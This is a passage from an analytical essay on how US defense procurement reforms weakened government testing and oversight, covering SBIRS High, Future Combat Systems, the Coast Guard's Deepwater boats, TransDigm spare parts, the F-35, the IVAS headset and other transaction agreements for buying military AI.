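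In 2001 the program passed its critical design review, which is meant to confirm that a design is stable enough to build, with half of its drawings complete. GAO considers 90 percent good practice. Engineers then had to make 39 changes to the first sensor because its electromagnetic noise threatened the satellite that would carry it, and delivery slipped by at least ten months. When testers examined the sensor in May 2003, they also found software faults that affected its ability to keep the Earth in view and track missiles.

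Senior officials learned how serious the problems with SBIRS High were mainly through its rising cost. Sensor problems and failed tests were already driving up costs in early 2001, and that fall a new estimate showed growth of more than $2 billion, or about 70 percent per unit. When a program's unit cost grows by 25 percent or more, the Nunn-McCurdy law requires the Secretary of Defense to certify to Congress, among other things, that the program is essential and has no cheaper equivalent before it can continue. The Pentagon certified SBIRS High in May 2002 and restructured it in August.

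The developmental tests had therefore found real faults, but the government was badly placed to act on them. The 2003 task force described cases in space programs in which government and contractor staff recognized problems but did not report them to senior officials, usually because they thought that they had been told not to or that nobody wanted to know. It called the SBIRS software test program excessively optimistic. It also urged the Air Force to review earlier engineering and test work, since an undetected fault might first appear in orbit, where engineers can do little about it.

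The restructuring brought tighter controls, more formal reviews and fees that depended on delivering specific capabilities. Costs kept rising anyway. Between 2002 and March 2005, the program breached the Nunn-McCurdy thresholds three times, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). GAO's *Space Acquisitions* shows that the estimate eventually rose from $4.4 billion to $12.2 billion, with one fewer satellite and some requirements deferred.

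### Future Combat Systems

The Army went further in 2003, when it hired Boeing as lead system integrator for Future Combat Systems. By 2007 the program consisted of 14 kinds of crewed and uncrewed vehicles and other systems, connected by a new information network that required an estimated 63 million lines of software. The Army planned to develop all of it in about five and a half years, less time than it usually took to develop one weapon. It concluded that it had too few people and knew too little about software and networks to manage the program alone.

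The first contract was an other transaction agreement, a form that falls outside most procurement law. The Army chose it for its flexibility. Under the agreement, Boeing built the program's basic operating software, with the Army's approval. As integrator, it also awarded the software for soldiers' displays to another part of Boeing after a competition. Members of Congress objected to using such an agreement for a program this large and risky, and the Army replaced it with a conventional contract in March 2006. The new contract included rules on certified cost data and barred Boeing and its main partner, Science Applications International Corporation, from competing for any more of the subcontracts.

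Boeing also shared the leadership of a combined test organization with the Army, advised on the number and type of prototypes to build, and led the developmental testing. The Army's test command normally conducts or monitors such tests, but here it had to rely on Boeing to plan and run enough of them, and to fix the problems they revealed, before its own operational tests could succeed. Some Army testers worried that they could not do enough independent testing while working so closely with the company. On the team developing the network, Boeing's side outnumbered the Army's 28 to 1, and some of the people counted as the Army's were contractors too.

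The payment schedule gave the Army little protection if the system performed poorly. The 2006 contract covered $15.2 billion of costs and offered a fee of up to $2.3 billion. Boeing could earn more than 80 percent of the fee by the critical design review in 2011, before the prototypes' capabilities were due to be demonstrated. To earn one payment of about $100 million, it had to complete tasks that included updating an analysis of the force's effectiveness, but the criteria didn't specify what the analysis had to show. Like most development contracts of this type, the agreement required Boeing to make its best efforts but did not hold it responsible if they failed.

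The Army's partnership with Boeing also made it harder to assign blame. In 2004 the Army added requirements and accepted responsibility for the resulting costs and delays, and it later paid Boeing its full incentive fee against the revised targets. When a lightweight armor the Army was developing performed worse than expected, the two sides agreed to raise the vehicles' weight limit from 24 to 29 tons, which made them too heavy for the C-130 transport aircraft. The change may well have been sensible, but the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, had warned in 2004 of a tension between the Army's roles as Boeing's teammate and customer.

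The Office of the Secretary of Defense could have provided the independent oversight that was missing. In May 2003 it approved development even though all 49 critical technologies were immature, which was contrary to its own policy. It promised another review after 18 months, but that review never took place. The program's estimated cost rose from $77.2 billion in 2003 to at least $150.5 billion in an independent 2006 estimate, both in 2003 dollars, but the office let the Army use the Army's own lower estimate in budget requests. The office also attributed nearly all of the Army's acknowledged cost increase to a change in the program's scope, so the increase did not trigger the Nunn-McCurdy law, which had forced a review of SBIRS.

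Outside auditors and cost analysts, rather than a failed test, exposed most of the trouble. In March 2007 Kenneth Krieg, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, called the Army's use of an integrator "experimental," according to Government Executive's *Officials describe risks in Army transformation program* (2007).

### Deepwater and the lengthened patrol boats

The Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), but it bought its new fleet in much the same way. Deepwater was a $24 billion, 25-year program for 91 cutters, 124 small boats and 244 aircraft, the largest purchase in the service's history, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The lead integrator was Integrated Coast Guard Systems. One early project was to lengthen 49 patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet, fit them with new electronics and use them until a new class of cutter was ready.

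The contractor delivered eight boats. On November 30, 2006, the Coast Guard withdrew all of them because their hulls were deforming and in some cases had breached. It had already restricted how crews could use the boats, which protected the crews but severely limited their missions.

The electronics had separate faults, which show more clearly how self-certification can go wrong. The contract required low-smoke cable throughout the refit, because the older kind gives off toxic fumes in a fire. It also required external equipment to withstand extreme weather. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) established that the contractor certified the boats as meeting both requirements when they met neither. About 85 cables on each boat were the wrong kind. Thirty components of the external electronics either failed the weather standard or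 had never been tested against it.

The Coast Guard should have been able to see this from the paperwork. On the certificate for the first boat, the *Matagorda*, the contractor wrote that no weather requirements applied and that certification was "not really beneficial," although the same document cited the military standard that set the limits. The Coast Guard said it learned of the weather problem only in July 2005, after accepting seven boats. For the cables, the contractor did ask in May 2004 for permission to depart from the contract. The Coast Guard agreed that December, when at least four boats already had the substitutes, without finding out how flammable or toxic they were.

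Michael DeKort, who had been Lockheed Martin's lead engineer on the project, made the problems public. He had raised them inside the company in 2003, according to POGO (2008), which wanted the Coast Guard to demand a larger refund. The inspector general began to investigate after a hotline complaint in February 2006 from someone who had tried for two and a half years to make the contractor comply.

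The inspector general upheld only two of the complaint's four allegations. The third was that the cable might let eavesdroppers pick up classified signals, but tests on two boats found that it leaked none. The fourth was that the security cameras left blind spots. The contractor had done what it promised, since the contract called for a video surveillance system without saying how much of the boat it should cover. A more careful test would have revealed the blind spots, but the Coast Guard would still have had no claim against the contractor, much as the Army would have had none against Ford for a gun that met its specifications.

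In August 2006 the contractor said that testing every external component would be "time consuming, expensive, and of limited value," and that the boats would probably never meet such weather. The second argument was weak, because the Coast Guard had planned to use the boats along the Atlantic and Pacific coasts as well, and only their structural problems had forced it to send them all to Florida. The Coast Guard still had no good option. Enforcing the contract would mean taking boats out of service for repairs when it was already short of them, and granting a waiver would leave its crews to bear the risk.

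### The loss of government expertise

The two Defense Science Board studies tried to explain failures like these across many programs. The 2003 task force found that the government's ability to manage space programs had "seriously eroded." At the Air Force's space acquisition center, authorized positions for engineering and management officers fell from 1,428 in 1992 to 856 in 2003. The center also lost many of its experienced officers. The number of colonels and lieutenant colonels fell by 62 percent, while authorized positions for lieutenants rose from 76 to 315. A typical program manager stayed for about two years, much less time than it takes to build a satellite.

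The task force also thought the Pentagon had begun to put cost ahead of a working product, and argued that this was a false economy. If the government buys 20 launches at $500 million each, it should expect to lose two at 90 percent reliability and one at 95 percent. Avoiding that loss saves $500 million, so the government could spend an extra $25 million on every launch to reach 95 percent and still break even. A manager whose main duty is to stay within budget this year has little incentive to spend the extra $25 million.

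The task force was easier on industry, where it found troublesome instances but no systemic problem. Its chairman, Thomas Young, had been president of Martin Marietta and retired from Lockheed Martin in 1995. His career in the industry is a reason to be cautious about how the task force divided the blame, but it doesn't discredit the findings on government staff, which rest on personnel figures.

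The 2008 study reported that about half of the programs that had completed their initial operational test since 2000 had failed to prove effective, suitable or both, mainly because their equipment was unreliable. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008), by a Pentagon testing official, put suitability failures as high as 80 percent for some types of equipment. The final test that Congress had designed in the 1980s could evidently still fail a weapon, but too many weapons were reaching it in poor condition.

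The services had cut their developmental testers by different amounts:

| Service | Change in staff | Who ran developmental tests afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Soldiers fell from 1,836 to 61 and civilians from 5,610 to 3,076 between 1991 and 2007, while contractors rose from 3,072 to 4,599 | Government testing became optional for each program |
| Navy | Down 10 percent | The government kept its hands-on role |
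| Air Force | Down about 15 percent since 1992, while the contractors' share rose from 20 to 50 percent | Control increasingly passed to the prime contractor |

Air Force testers wrote about 200 reports a year on developmental tests in the 1980s and about 50 a year from the mid-1990s. At one acquisition center, the number of reliability engineers fell from 50 in 1997 to five in 2007. Some contracts from the late 1990s also lacked clauses giving the government access to the contractor's test data, so even a government expert might have had nothing to examine. The initial contract for one program shared by several services contained no suitability requirements. The system's software crashed so often in its operational test that testers gave up.

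Most programs had also abandoned a practice called reliability growth, in which engineers test a system continually during development, fix each fault as it appears and test again. In the 1980s, programs that used it had on average quadrupled the time their systems ran between failures. Without it, engineers often learned about faults too late to change the design at a reasonable price. The V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, needed five more years of development and over $1 billion to resolve its suitability problems. Officials usually knew about a system's major shortcomings before its operational test, but they rarely postponed the test, because money was short and troops were waiting.

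The board wrote that the loss of reliability growth might have come from the departure of experienced staff and from short-sighted savings, and not directly from the reforms. It also warned that no amount of testing could rescue a badly planned program. The Navy's record supports the board's caution about blaming the reforms. The Navy kept government testers in charge, yet in 264 operational tests between 1999 and 2007 it found only about two-thirds of its programs suitable. That may be better than the average for all the services, though the two sets of figures don't cover the same kinds of program. Still, many systems failed even though the government had never handed their testing to the contractor.

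### The correction

Some limits on integrators came from changes to individual programs. The Army's 2006 contract for Future Combat Systems stopped Boeing from competing for more subcontracts. Congress then ordered GAO to study the integrator's role and required the office of the Secretary of Defense to hold a formal decision meeting on the program, which the Pentagon scheduled for 2009. GAO advised officials to treat any proposal for a lead system integrator as a warning that the government might be attempting something it couldn't manage. In September 2008, the Coast Guard awarded the contract for its next patrol boats directly to Bollinger Shipyards, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2012).

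Congress addressed the broader loss of expertise with the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. The Pentagon had broken up its central office for developmental testing in 1999, and the 2008 study had found that nobody at headquarters had the authority and staff to oversee that work. GAO reported that by 2010 the Pentagon had set up new offices for developmental testing and systems engineering and appointed a director for each. The directors had to approve programs' plans for testing and engineering, and they had already assessed 42 major programs. The Pentagon had also acted on its own in July 2008, when its acquisition chief told the services to write new policies on reliability, according to DOT&E.

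The act gave developmental testing an advocate at headquarters, but experienced testers take years to train. The Defense Science Board (2024) was still making recommendations about a trained test workforce and the roles of the Pentagon's oversight offices.

### Delegation and concentration as causes

Delegated oversight best explains the faulty Deepwater electronics. The requirements were clear and meeting them took no new science, and the inspector general concluded that the Coast Guard would have noticed the weather problem if it had reviewed the contractor's certificates. Delegated oversight may not explain the hull failure, which the inspector general treated as unrelated and whose cause he did not examine.

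Delegation explains less of what happened to SBIRS. An independent team that reviewed the program in 2002 blamed a premature start, underestimated complexity and a breakdown in management by both the government and the contractor. The Air Force had postponed the satellites by two years in 1998 to pay for other things, and the program office and contractor spent 25 of the contract's first 60 months replanning. Costs kept rising after the government reasserted control. This suggests that closer supervision would not have been enough, although the evidence is imperfect because the new managers inherited a flawed design.

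The Army hired Boeing as the integrator for Future Combat Systems partly because it had taken on more than it could manage. A larger government staff would still have faced 49 immature technologies. But the arrangement made it harder for the Army to check the work independently or to hold Boeing accountable for results.

The case against market concentration is weaker because companies had competed for the SBIRS contract, and the 2003 task force thought competition had made matters worse. Bidders for space programs offered the lowest price they could defend. The company already doing the work, which knew the real costs, lost more than 90 percent of the time. The government then often cut its budget to match the winning bid. The task force estimated that a program that would most likely cost $5 billion might start with a budget of $2.5 billion. The task force recommended holding fewer competitions.

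The mergers may still have contributed. The task force observed that as the industry shrank, winning a major program became a matter of "life or death" for a company, which encouraged extreme optimism in bids. This is plausible, but the task force didn't measure it. In Deepwater, the problem was closer to a failure to use existing competition. According to Government Executive's *Big Contracts, Big Problems* (2007), GAO head David Walker said the Coast Guard had not held its integrator accountable for achieving competition among suppliers.

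A recent program suggests that more suppliers would not have solved the management problems. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency has divided the first generations of its missile-tracking satellites among six prime contractors, including newer companies such as SpaceX. But GAO found that the Pentagon has no reliable estimate of what the satellites will cost over their lifetime, according to Breaking Defense's *SDA must be more realistic about real risks in pricey satellite tracking* (2026).

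The number of suppliers seems to matter more once a program has failed and the government wants to switch suppliers. The Coast Guard could turn to another shipyard for its patrol boats. The Army, however, had made Boeing responsible for planning improvements to Future Combat Systems, which GAO warned could make the company indispensable.

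## Why tests lose force when there is one supplier, 2009 to 2025

Congress intended the 2009 reforms to help the Pentagon find faults earlier. But a test puts pressure on a supplier only if the buyer can respond to a bad result, for example by canceling an order, switching to a rival or withholding payment until the supplier makes repairs. A buyer with one supplier has fewer of these options, and it tends to lose more of them the longer it uses the product.

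### How a buyer becomes dependent

Suppose the Pentagon chooses one company's drone, trains operators and builds workshops to maintain it. It would lose most of that investment if it switched to another company's drone, so the supplier can ask for a higher price or a later deadline in the next negotiation. Economists call this hold-up. It can happen without dishonesty or a breach of contract, because no contract for a complicated weapon can settle every future repair, upgrade and spare part in advance.

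How far hold-up can go depends on switching costs, which include retraining, new equipment and the months or years that troops spend without a working system. If a rival offers an equally good drone and switching would cost $100 million, the current supplier can charge up to about $100 million more than the rival before the Pentagon would do better to switch. If no other company makes such a drone, the main limit is how much the Pentagon needs it. Switching costs rise as more of the military relies on one company's product. This could happen under the Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, which is worth up to $10 billion according to Toh and Ayoub.

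A supplier can keep switching costs high by controlling technical data, such as the engineering drawings and manuals that another company would need to repair or copy its product. The Pentagon may use and share these data only as its license, known as data rights, allows. According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), the government generally gets unlimited rights to what it alone paid to develop, and narrower rights to what a company developed at its own expense. It also gets unlimited rights to the data it needs to operate and maintain the product, except for detailed manufacturing or process data, which some repairs require.

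The rule makes sense because few companies would pay to develop a design that the government could give to a competitor. But a company that develops a product with its investors' money, as venture-backed companies often do, starts with more control over the data than one that works entirely at public expense. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check proprietary AI systems and monitor their performance.

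All five in-service weapons programs that GAO studied depended on the original makers for some maintenance because the programs lacked data or the rights to use it. Maintainers of the F/A-18 fighter had tried for more than a decade to buy the rights to some radio-frequency cables. Only the original maker could produce the cables, so maintainers took them from grounded aircraft. GAO deliberately chose programs with known data problems, but when the Pentagon surveyed more than 200 programs, half of those that responded also had gaps in their data or rights that hindered competition or the government's own repair work.

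Pentagon specialists told GAO that programs' leverage to obtain data is greatest early on. But officials know least then about what they will need, and asking for everything can raise the price or discourage companies from bidding. A buyer can regain some leverage later if it has new business to offer. The Army, for example, obtained a complete set of product data for a new weapon system on its Stryker armored vehicle when it paid for the upgrade.

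### What a test is worth to the buyer

This example uses invented numbers to show how dependence affects the value of a test. A system is worth 50 to the buyer if it is good and −40 if it is defective, since a defective weapon can get soldiers killed. The chance of a defect is 0.3. If the buyer fields the system untested, the expected value (the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances) is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 40 = 23.

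Now suppose the buyer can run a perfect test first. If the system passes, the buyer fields it and gets 50. If it fails, the buyer takes the best option left:

| Buyer's situation | Best option after a failed test | Value of that option | Expected value with the test | Gain from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier offers a system worth 20 | Switch | 20 | 41 | 18 |
| No second supplier, but doing nothing costs 0 | Do nothing | 0 | 35 | 12 |
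| No second supplier, and doing nothing costs 60 | Field the defective system | −40 | 23 | 0 |
| As in the row above, but a repair costs 15 | Repair | 35 | 45.5 | 22.5 |

The gain from testing is the chance of a defect multiplied by how much better the buyer can do once it knows about the defect. Switching to the second supplier improves the outcome by 60, from −40 to 20, so the gain is 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the buyer has no alternative, and going without would leave a gap in its defenses with an outcome of −60, it does better with the defective system, at −40. The buyer then fields the system whatever the test shows, so the gain from testing is zero.

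A buyer that depends on one supplier cannot credibly threaten to cancel, but testing is still valuable if the fault can be repaired. Spending 15 on the repair turns a defective system into a good one, and the buyer gains 22.5 from testing.

The buyer's share of that value depends on who sets the repair price. If only the supplier can do the work and the buyer can't cancel, the buyer would be better off paying anything up to 90 than fielding the defective system. A supplier that charged close to 90 would take nearly all the benefit of the test. With the second supplier available, the first could charge no more than 30, because the buyer would switch at any higher price.

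The gain from testing also shrinks if the buyer pays before it tests. Suppose the values above already include a price of 30, and the buyer can do without the system at no further cost. A test before payment gains 12, as in the table. After payment the buyer can't get its 30 back, so putting a defective system in a warehouse is worth −30, compared with −40 for fielding it, and the gain falls to 3.

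These figures leave out the effect on the supplier's behavior. A supplier that earns 10 from a sale, and loses the sale if its system fails, would spend up to 2 to cut the chance of a defect from 0.3 to 0.1. If the buyer will take the system anyway, the supplier no longer has that reason to spend. Real tests also cost money and miss some faults, so they are less valuable than the perfect test assumed here. But a test can show troops which conditions to avoid, which is useful even when they have to use a defective weapon.

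The buyer also needs to know whether a fault can be fixed, and with AI this may be hard to judge from outside the company. The Brennan Center points out that technology companies often give the military little information about how they train and refine their AI. It worries that testers will struggle to tell a failed concept from a setback that engineers can overcome. A buyer who can't tell has to ask the supplier, which has a great deal to lose by saying the fault is permanent.

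### TransDigm's spare parts

Some of the clearest evidence of hold-up comes from the price of aircraft parts. TransDigm, which private equity funds owned until 2006, buys manufacturers of specialized parts that nobody else makes. It considers up to 400 companies a year, rejects most because their parts aren't specialized, and usually buys two or three, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021).

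Company officials told the auditors that several manufacturers compete to supply a part while an aircraft is in development, and that the winner often becomes the only source from then on. TransDigm estimates that it can sell parts for some aircraft for 45 to 60 years, from the start of production until the last aircraft built is retired.

The 1962 law on certified cost data rarely applied to these parts. Its threshold was $750,000 until July 2018 and $2 million afterward, and the Pentagon usually buys spare parts in small quantities. From January 2017 to June 2019, more than 95 percent of the Pentagon's contracts with TransDigm fell below the threshold. The Brennan Center writes that TransDigm arranged this, but the inspector general's summary attributes it to the small orders.

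Below the threshold, contracting officers could ask for uncertified cost data but couldn't require them. They asked for data on 26 of the 107 parts in the audit and received them for two. They mostly relied on methods such as comparing the price with earlier prices, which doesn't help if the earlier prices were also too high. In an article on a previous audit, Federal News Network reported that at least five contracting officers had needed a part so urgently that they had to pay whatever TransDigm asked.

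The inspector general then obtained cost data for 152 of the 153 contracts and calculated that TransDigm had made at least $20.8 million in excess profit. That was more than half of the $38.3 million it collected on the contracts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm*. The share may be lower across all of TransDigm's defense sales, since the audit answered a request from Congress about contracts in two price ranges. An earlier audit, DoD OIG's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019), had found excess profit on 46 of 47 parts, and the company refunded $16.1 million. TransDigm could evidently supply the cost data to auditors, so the contracting officers seem to have lacked the leverage to get them.

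The Pentagon had much less buying power over TransDigm than over the big contractors that Carril and Duggan studied, because it was a small customer of TransDigm. In fiscal year 2018, 13 of the 19 TransDigm businesses in the audit made about a tenth or less of their sales directly to the Pentagon. Developers of general-purpose AI models also sell mainly to civilian customers, so the Pentagon may have less influence over them than over a company that makes only weapons.

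### The F-35 and its technical data

The Pentagon would find it very hard to abandon the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin's jet is replacing several older aircraft, including the Air Force's F-16, and the Pentagon considers it vital to combat operations. The Pentagon also bought large numbers of the jets before it had finished developing them. The original development program ended in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the U.S. services already had about 450 of the jets in fiscal year 2021, or about 18 percent of the roughly 2,500 they plan to buy. That is well over the 10 percent above which the Secretary of Defense must justify low-rate production.

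Buying an aircraft early is costly even if nobody would have canceled it. The Navy, for example, had to refit its F/A-18s. F-35 officials told GAO that continuous development has left several configurations in service, each with its own maintenance practices and parts.

Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time that U.S. F-35s could fly and perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 percent. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 drop partly to the program's acceptance of new jets that couldn't perform their missions because software was late. The program acted much like the buyer in the illustration who fields a defective system because the alternative is worse. The contract with Lockheed Martin also did little to penalize poor results. From 2020 to 2023, the company could earn part of its incentive fee at readiness levels below what the services required.

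Tests of the F-35 should still be valuable, since most of its faults are presumably repairable, but the government often lacks the technical data to make the repairs itself. In 2014 GAO recommended that the Pentagon establish which F-35 data it had the rights to, which it needed and what they would cost. The program released its intellectual property strategy in July 2025, but GAO said in 2026 that the Pentagon had still not fully carried out the recommendation. Officials told GAO in 2023 that the price of data and long negotiations with suppliers had kept many maintenance projects from starting. Maintainers can't repair significant corrosion without contractors' help, and they say there aren't enough contractors to provide it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a GAO review found military depots could repair only 44 of 68 core components, partly because they lacked data.

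POGO's *The F-35 and the Captured State* blames lopsided contracts that Lockheed Martin obtained with the help of compliant officials. A less sinister explanation may also apply, since GAO notes that the Pentagon used to prefer having contractors maintain its weapons and therefore bought less data. Either way, the government gave up much of its control when it signed the early contracts, and buying it back has been slow and expensive.

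Lack of technical data is only part of the reason that so many F-35s can't fly their missions. The F-35 program office mainly blames years of underspending on spare parts and repair capacity. It estimates that the services need to spend $13.7 billion more than planned through fiscal year 2031. Better access to drawings wouldn't immediately produce the missing parts, some of which manufacturers can't make fast enough. But the office's recovery plan doesn't address access to technical data, and GAO considers that omission a risk to the plan.

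### The IVAS headset

The Army was much less dependent on its Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that projects maps, sensor images and other information into a soldier's view. Microsoft based it on its commercial HoloLens, and later prototypes used AI to detect and classify objects. The Army's agreement with Microsoft had a ceiling of about $22 billion over ten years, but the Army ended up spending about $1.8 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026) dates the agreement to November 2018, whereas MeriTalk's *DoD OIG Scorches AR Headset Purchase Process, Warns $22B Could Be Wasted* dates it to March 2021.

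The Army planned to develop the headset around the opinions of soldiers, who tried successive versions in the field and answered surveys. The program's success was supposed to depend on whether they accepted the product. But officials had never set a minimum level of acceptance, according to DoD OIG's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022). Without one, no survey result could clearly count as a failure. The Army had been stricter with the Sergeant York gun, deciding before the battle trials how much the gun had to reduce losses.

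The inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on IVAS, a headset that soldiers might not want to use. FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B* reports that the Army called the warning "inflammatory" and said its regulations already covered such measures. The dollar figure was a worst case, but the inspector general was right that a standard was missing.

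The first version did badly in operational testing in 2022. Soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly than with their existing equipment, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*. They also reported disorientation, headaches, motion sickness, eyestrain and neck strain. Representative Robert Wittman said most of the soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. Some users of commercial headsets have similar symptoms, so the cause may be the technology in general and not only Microsoft's design.

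The Army kept buying headsets, 5,000 of version 1.0 in 2022 and 5,000 of version 1.1 in 2023. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Army had limited evidence from realistic tests when it produced them, and that it never put version 1.1 through an operational test. Congress had tried to make the Army test first by holding back $350 million until the Army completed its initial operational test and briefed the appropriations committees. But the Army could meet that condition even if the headset failed the test.

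Version 1.2 of the IVAS headset was supposed to correct the earlier faults. The Army says this version sufficiently improved reliability and low-light performance but cost too much to produce in large numbers. GAO found that the Army had not adequately fixed the low-light problems or the weight on soldiers' helmets. The Army canceled an April 2025 operational assessment that might have settled the disagreement. Microsoft had asked in February to transfer its contract to Anduril, and the Army approved the transfer in April, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*.

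The tests revealed the faults, and the Army eventually acted on them. It will not field any of the nearly 10,000 headsets from the first two versions, citing soldiers' feedback and unacceptable reliability. But it decided this only after completing the purchase. Testing therefore spared most soldiers a bad headset without saving the money already spent, as with the test after payment in the illustration. The tests also did not save the other $20 billion under the ceiling, because the Army had never committed to spending it.

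Dependence on Microsoft explains little of this failure. The Army had one headset supplier, but soldiers could keep using their existing night-vision equipment, which performed at least as well. The Army could therefore reject the headset, whereas the services could hardly do without the F-35. The Army lost its money because it bought the headsets before it had good evidence they worked. Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general, also told a House hearing that the Army's fast-moving requirements had led the program to adopt immature technology.

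The Army now has two companies working on a successor, called Soldier Borne Mission Command. It awarded Anduril $159 million and a start-up called Rivet $195 million for prototypes, so it may have an alternative if soldiers reject one design. It can't reuse components from the first two versions because their design wasn't modular, though it says the successor's will be. Some of the soldiers' feedback may still be useful, and Anduril says its design draws on 260,000 hours of it, according to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026). GAO reports that the new contractor will also assess version 1.2 headsets continuously with Army brigades. This is a good way to find repairable faults, but the Army will need testing by people who don't work for the seller before mass production.

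## New contract routes and the checks they remove, 2014 to 2026

The Army bought the IVAS headset through an other transaction agreement, a form of contract it had tried with Boeing for Future Combat Systems and abandoned in 2006. Since then, Congress has made these agreements and several other routes around the ordinary procurement rules much easier to use. Lawmakers and officials wanted to attract companies from outside the traditional defense industry. Two of those companies, SpaceX and Palantir, won defense contracts partly by suing the government.

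### SpaceX, Palantir and the Defense Innovation Unit

In early 2014 United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, was the only company the Air Force had certified for its main satellite launch program. The Air Force had ordered 36 rocket cores from the company in an $11 billion sole-source deal, according to SpaceNews. It had planned to open another 14 missions to competition, but in March it deferred roughly half of them. SpaceX sued in April and asked the Court of Federal Claims to void a large part of the deal.

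SpaceX settled in January 2015 without getting the deal reopened. It dropped its claims, and the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition and to speed up certification of SpaceX's rocket. Defense One (2015) noted that the details of the settlement remained sealed. Fortune (2015) reported that SpaceX won certification that May, which gave it the right to compete. By 2025 it was the youngest of the 40 largest defense contractors.

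The Air Force still required a technical examination of whether SpaceX's rocket worked before accepting the company as the military's second launch provider. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said of certification, "This is real engineering work that needs to be demonstrated," according to Fox News.

Palantir challenged a different barrier. The Army planned to pay a single contractor to develop a new version of its main system for processing intelligence. Palantir thought the Army should consider buying Gotham instead, a data platform the company already sold. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 requires agencies to determine, before they invite bids, whether a commercial product could meet their needs. They must consider changes to the product and, within reason, to their own requirements.

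The Army's research was inconsistent. A 2014 study by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, recommended building the system on commercial products, and an Army analysis of July 2015 favored combining commercial products with new development. But another Army report that month concluded, with little explanation, that no commercial product would suffice. The Army invited bids in December 2015, and Palantir sued in June 2016 after GAO denied its protest. The Court of Federal Claims blocked the Army's plan, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the injunction on September 7, 2018, in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*.

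The judges ruled that the Army had never properly determined whether a commercial product would meet its needs, not that Gotham was the better product. In its advisory *Palantir* (2018), the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote that the case could become one of the decade's most significant procurement precedents.

The preference for commercial products also affects testing. The Federal Circuit quoted a 1994 Senate report that argued that buying proven products can reduce the need for "expensive product testing." That is reasonable for a truck that thousands of civilians already drive, but less convincing for software that banks use to detect fraud, because the banks' experience shows little about how it performs when an enemy is jamming the network.

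The Pentagon also set up the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015 to buy technology from Silicon Valley, largely through other transaction agreements. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2023 the unit awarded 450 prototype agreements, and 62 of them, about 14 percent, led to production, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Some of the later prototypes may have needed more time to reach production.

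The unit had trouble checking what AI companies told it. In 2021 it began asking vendors to explain on worksheets how they evaluated their systems and prevented manipulation of their models. Toh and Ayoub cite the unit's own 2022 review, which found that contractors tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The review described the Pentagon as "dependent on vendors to self-monitor." The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025.

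### Four routes

The Pentagon now has four main ways to buy military AI with fewer of the checks that Congress created between 1962 and 1990:

| Route | How it works | Checks it removes or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreement | A contract outside most procurement law, for prototypes and the production that follows | Competition rules, certified cost data, standard rights in data |
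| Commercial solutions opening | A buying procedure in which every product counts as commercial | Certified cost data |
| Commercial-item exemption | An exemption for products of a type that the public uses | Certified cost data |
| Middle tier of acquisition | A fast track to a prototype or a fielded system within five years | Program reviews, automatic supervision by the operational test office |

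Officials can combine these routes because they choose the form of contract separately from the fast track. In 2023, for example, the Army put a new air-defense missile on the middle tier and awarded two other-transaction agreements for prototypes. Army officials told GAO that the combination let them meet an accelerated schedule. They expect to move the missile to the standard route for major programs when low-rate production begins in fiscal year 2028. That move should restore the standard testing duties.

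### Other transaction agreements

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main set of procurement rules, doesn't apply to other transaction agreements, so officials and companies negotiate the terms from scratch. Congress allowed the Pentagon's research agency to use these agreements for research in 1989, and later let the whole department use them, for prototypes and production too.

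The Pentagon may use an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype if at least one "nontraditional defense contractor" takes a significant part, or if all the significant participants are nontraditional contractors or small businesses. It may also use one if the companies pay at least a third of the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*. In exceptional circumstances, a senior official can approve an agreement that meets none of these conditions.

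A company legally counts as "nontraditional" if, for at least a year, it has not worked on a Pentagon contract subject to full coverage under the government's cost accounting standards. Large companies such as Microsoft, Google and Palantir have qualified. A traditional prime contractor can also take part if it brings in a nontraditional partner to supply a key technology or do a significant amount of the work.

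These agreements are exempt from the statutes on competition and certified cost data. Toh and Ayoub add that the agreements give contractors more freedom to keep the intellectual property in technology that the government paid to develop. Some agreements also let the company withdraw without the government's consent, which a standard contract generally doesn't allow.

The agreements include some competition, but mostly at the beginning. If the Pentagon chose a prototype's maker competitively and the prototype succeeded, it can order production from that company without inviting other bids. Officials on two programs told GAO that this was the main benefit, because it saves time. But the Pentagon then holds its only competition when it knows least about the product, and a company that wins a small contest can get a far larger order.

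The prototype agreement also sets the criteria for success, which don't have to include the kind of operational test that a major program must complete before full production. A vague standard can let a weak product through, as it did with IVAS. A bill called the FoRGED Act proposed allowing production agreements without a prototype. Contracting officials told GAO that this might attract more nontraditional companies but would require careful vetting, because there would be no prototype phase in which to test the technology.

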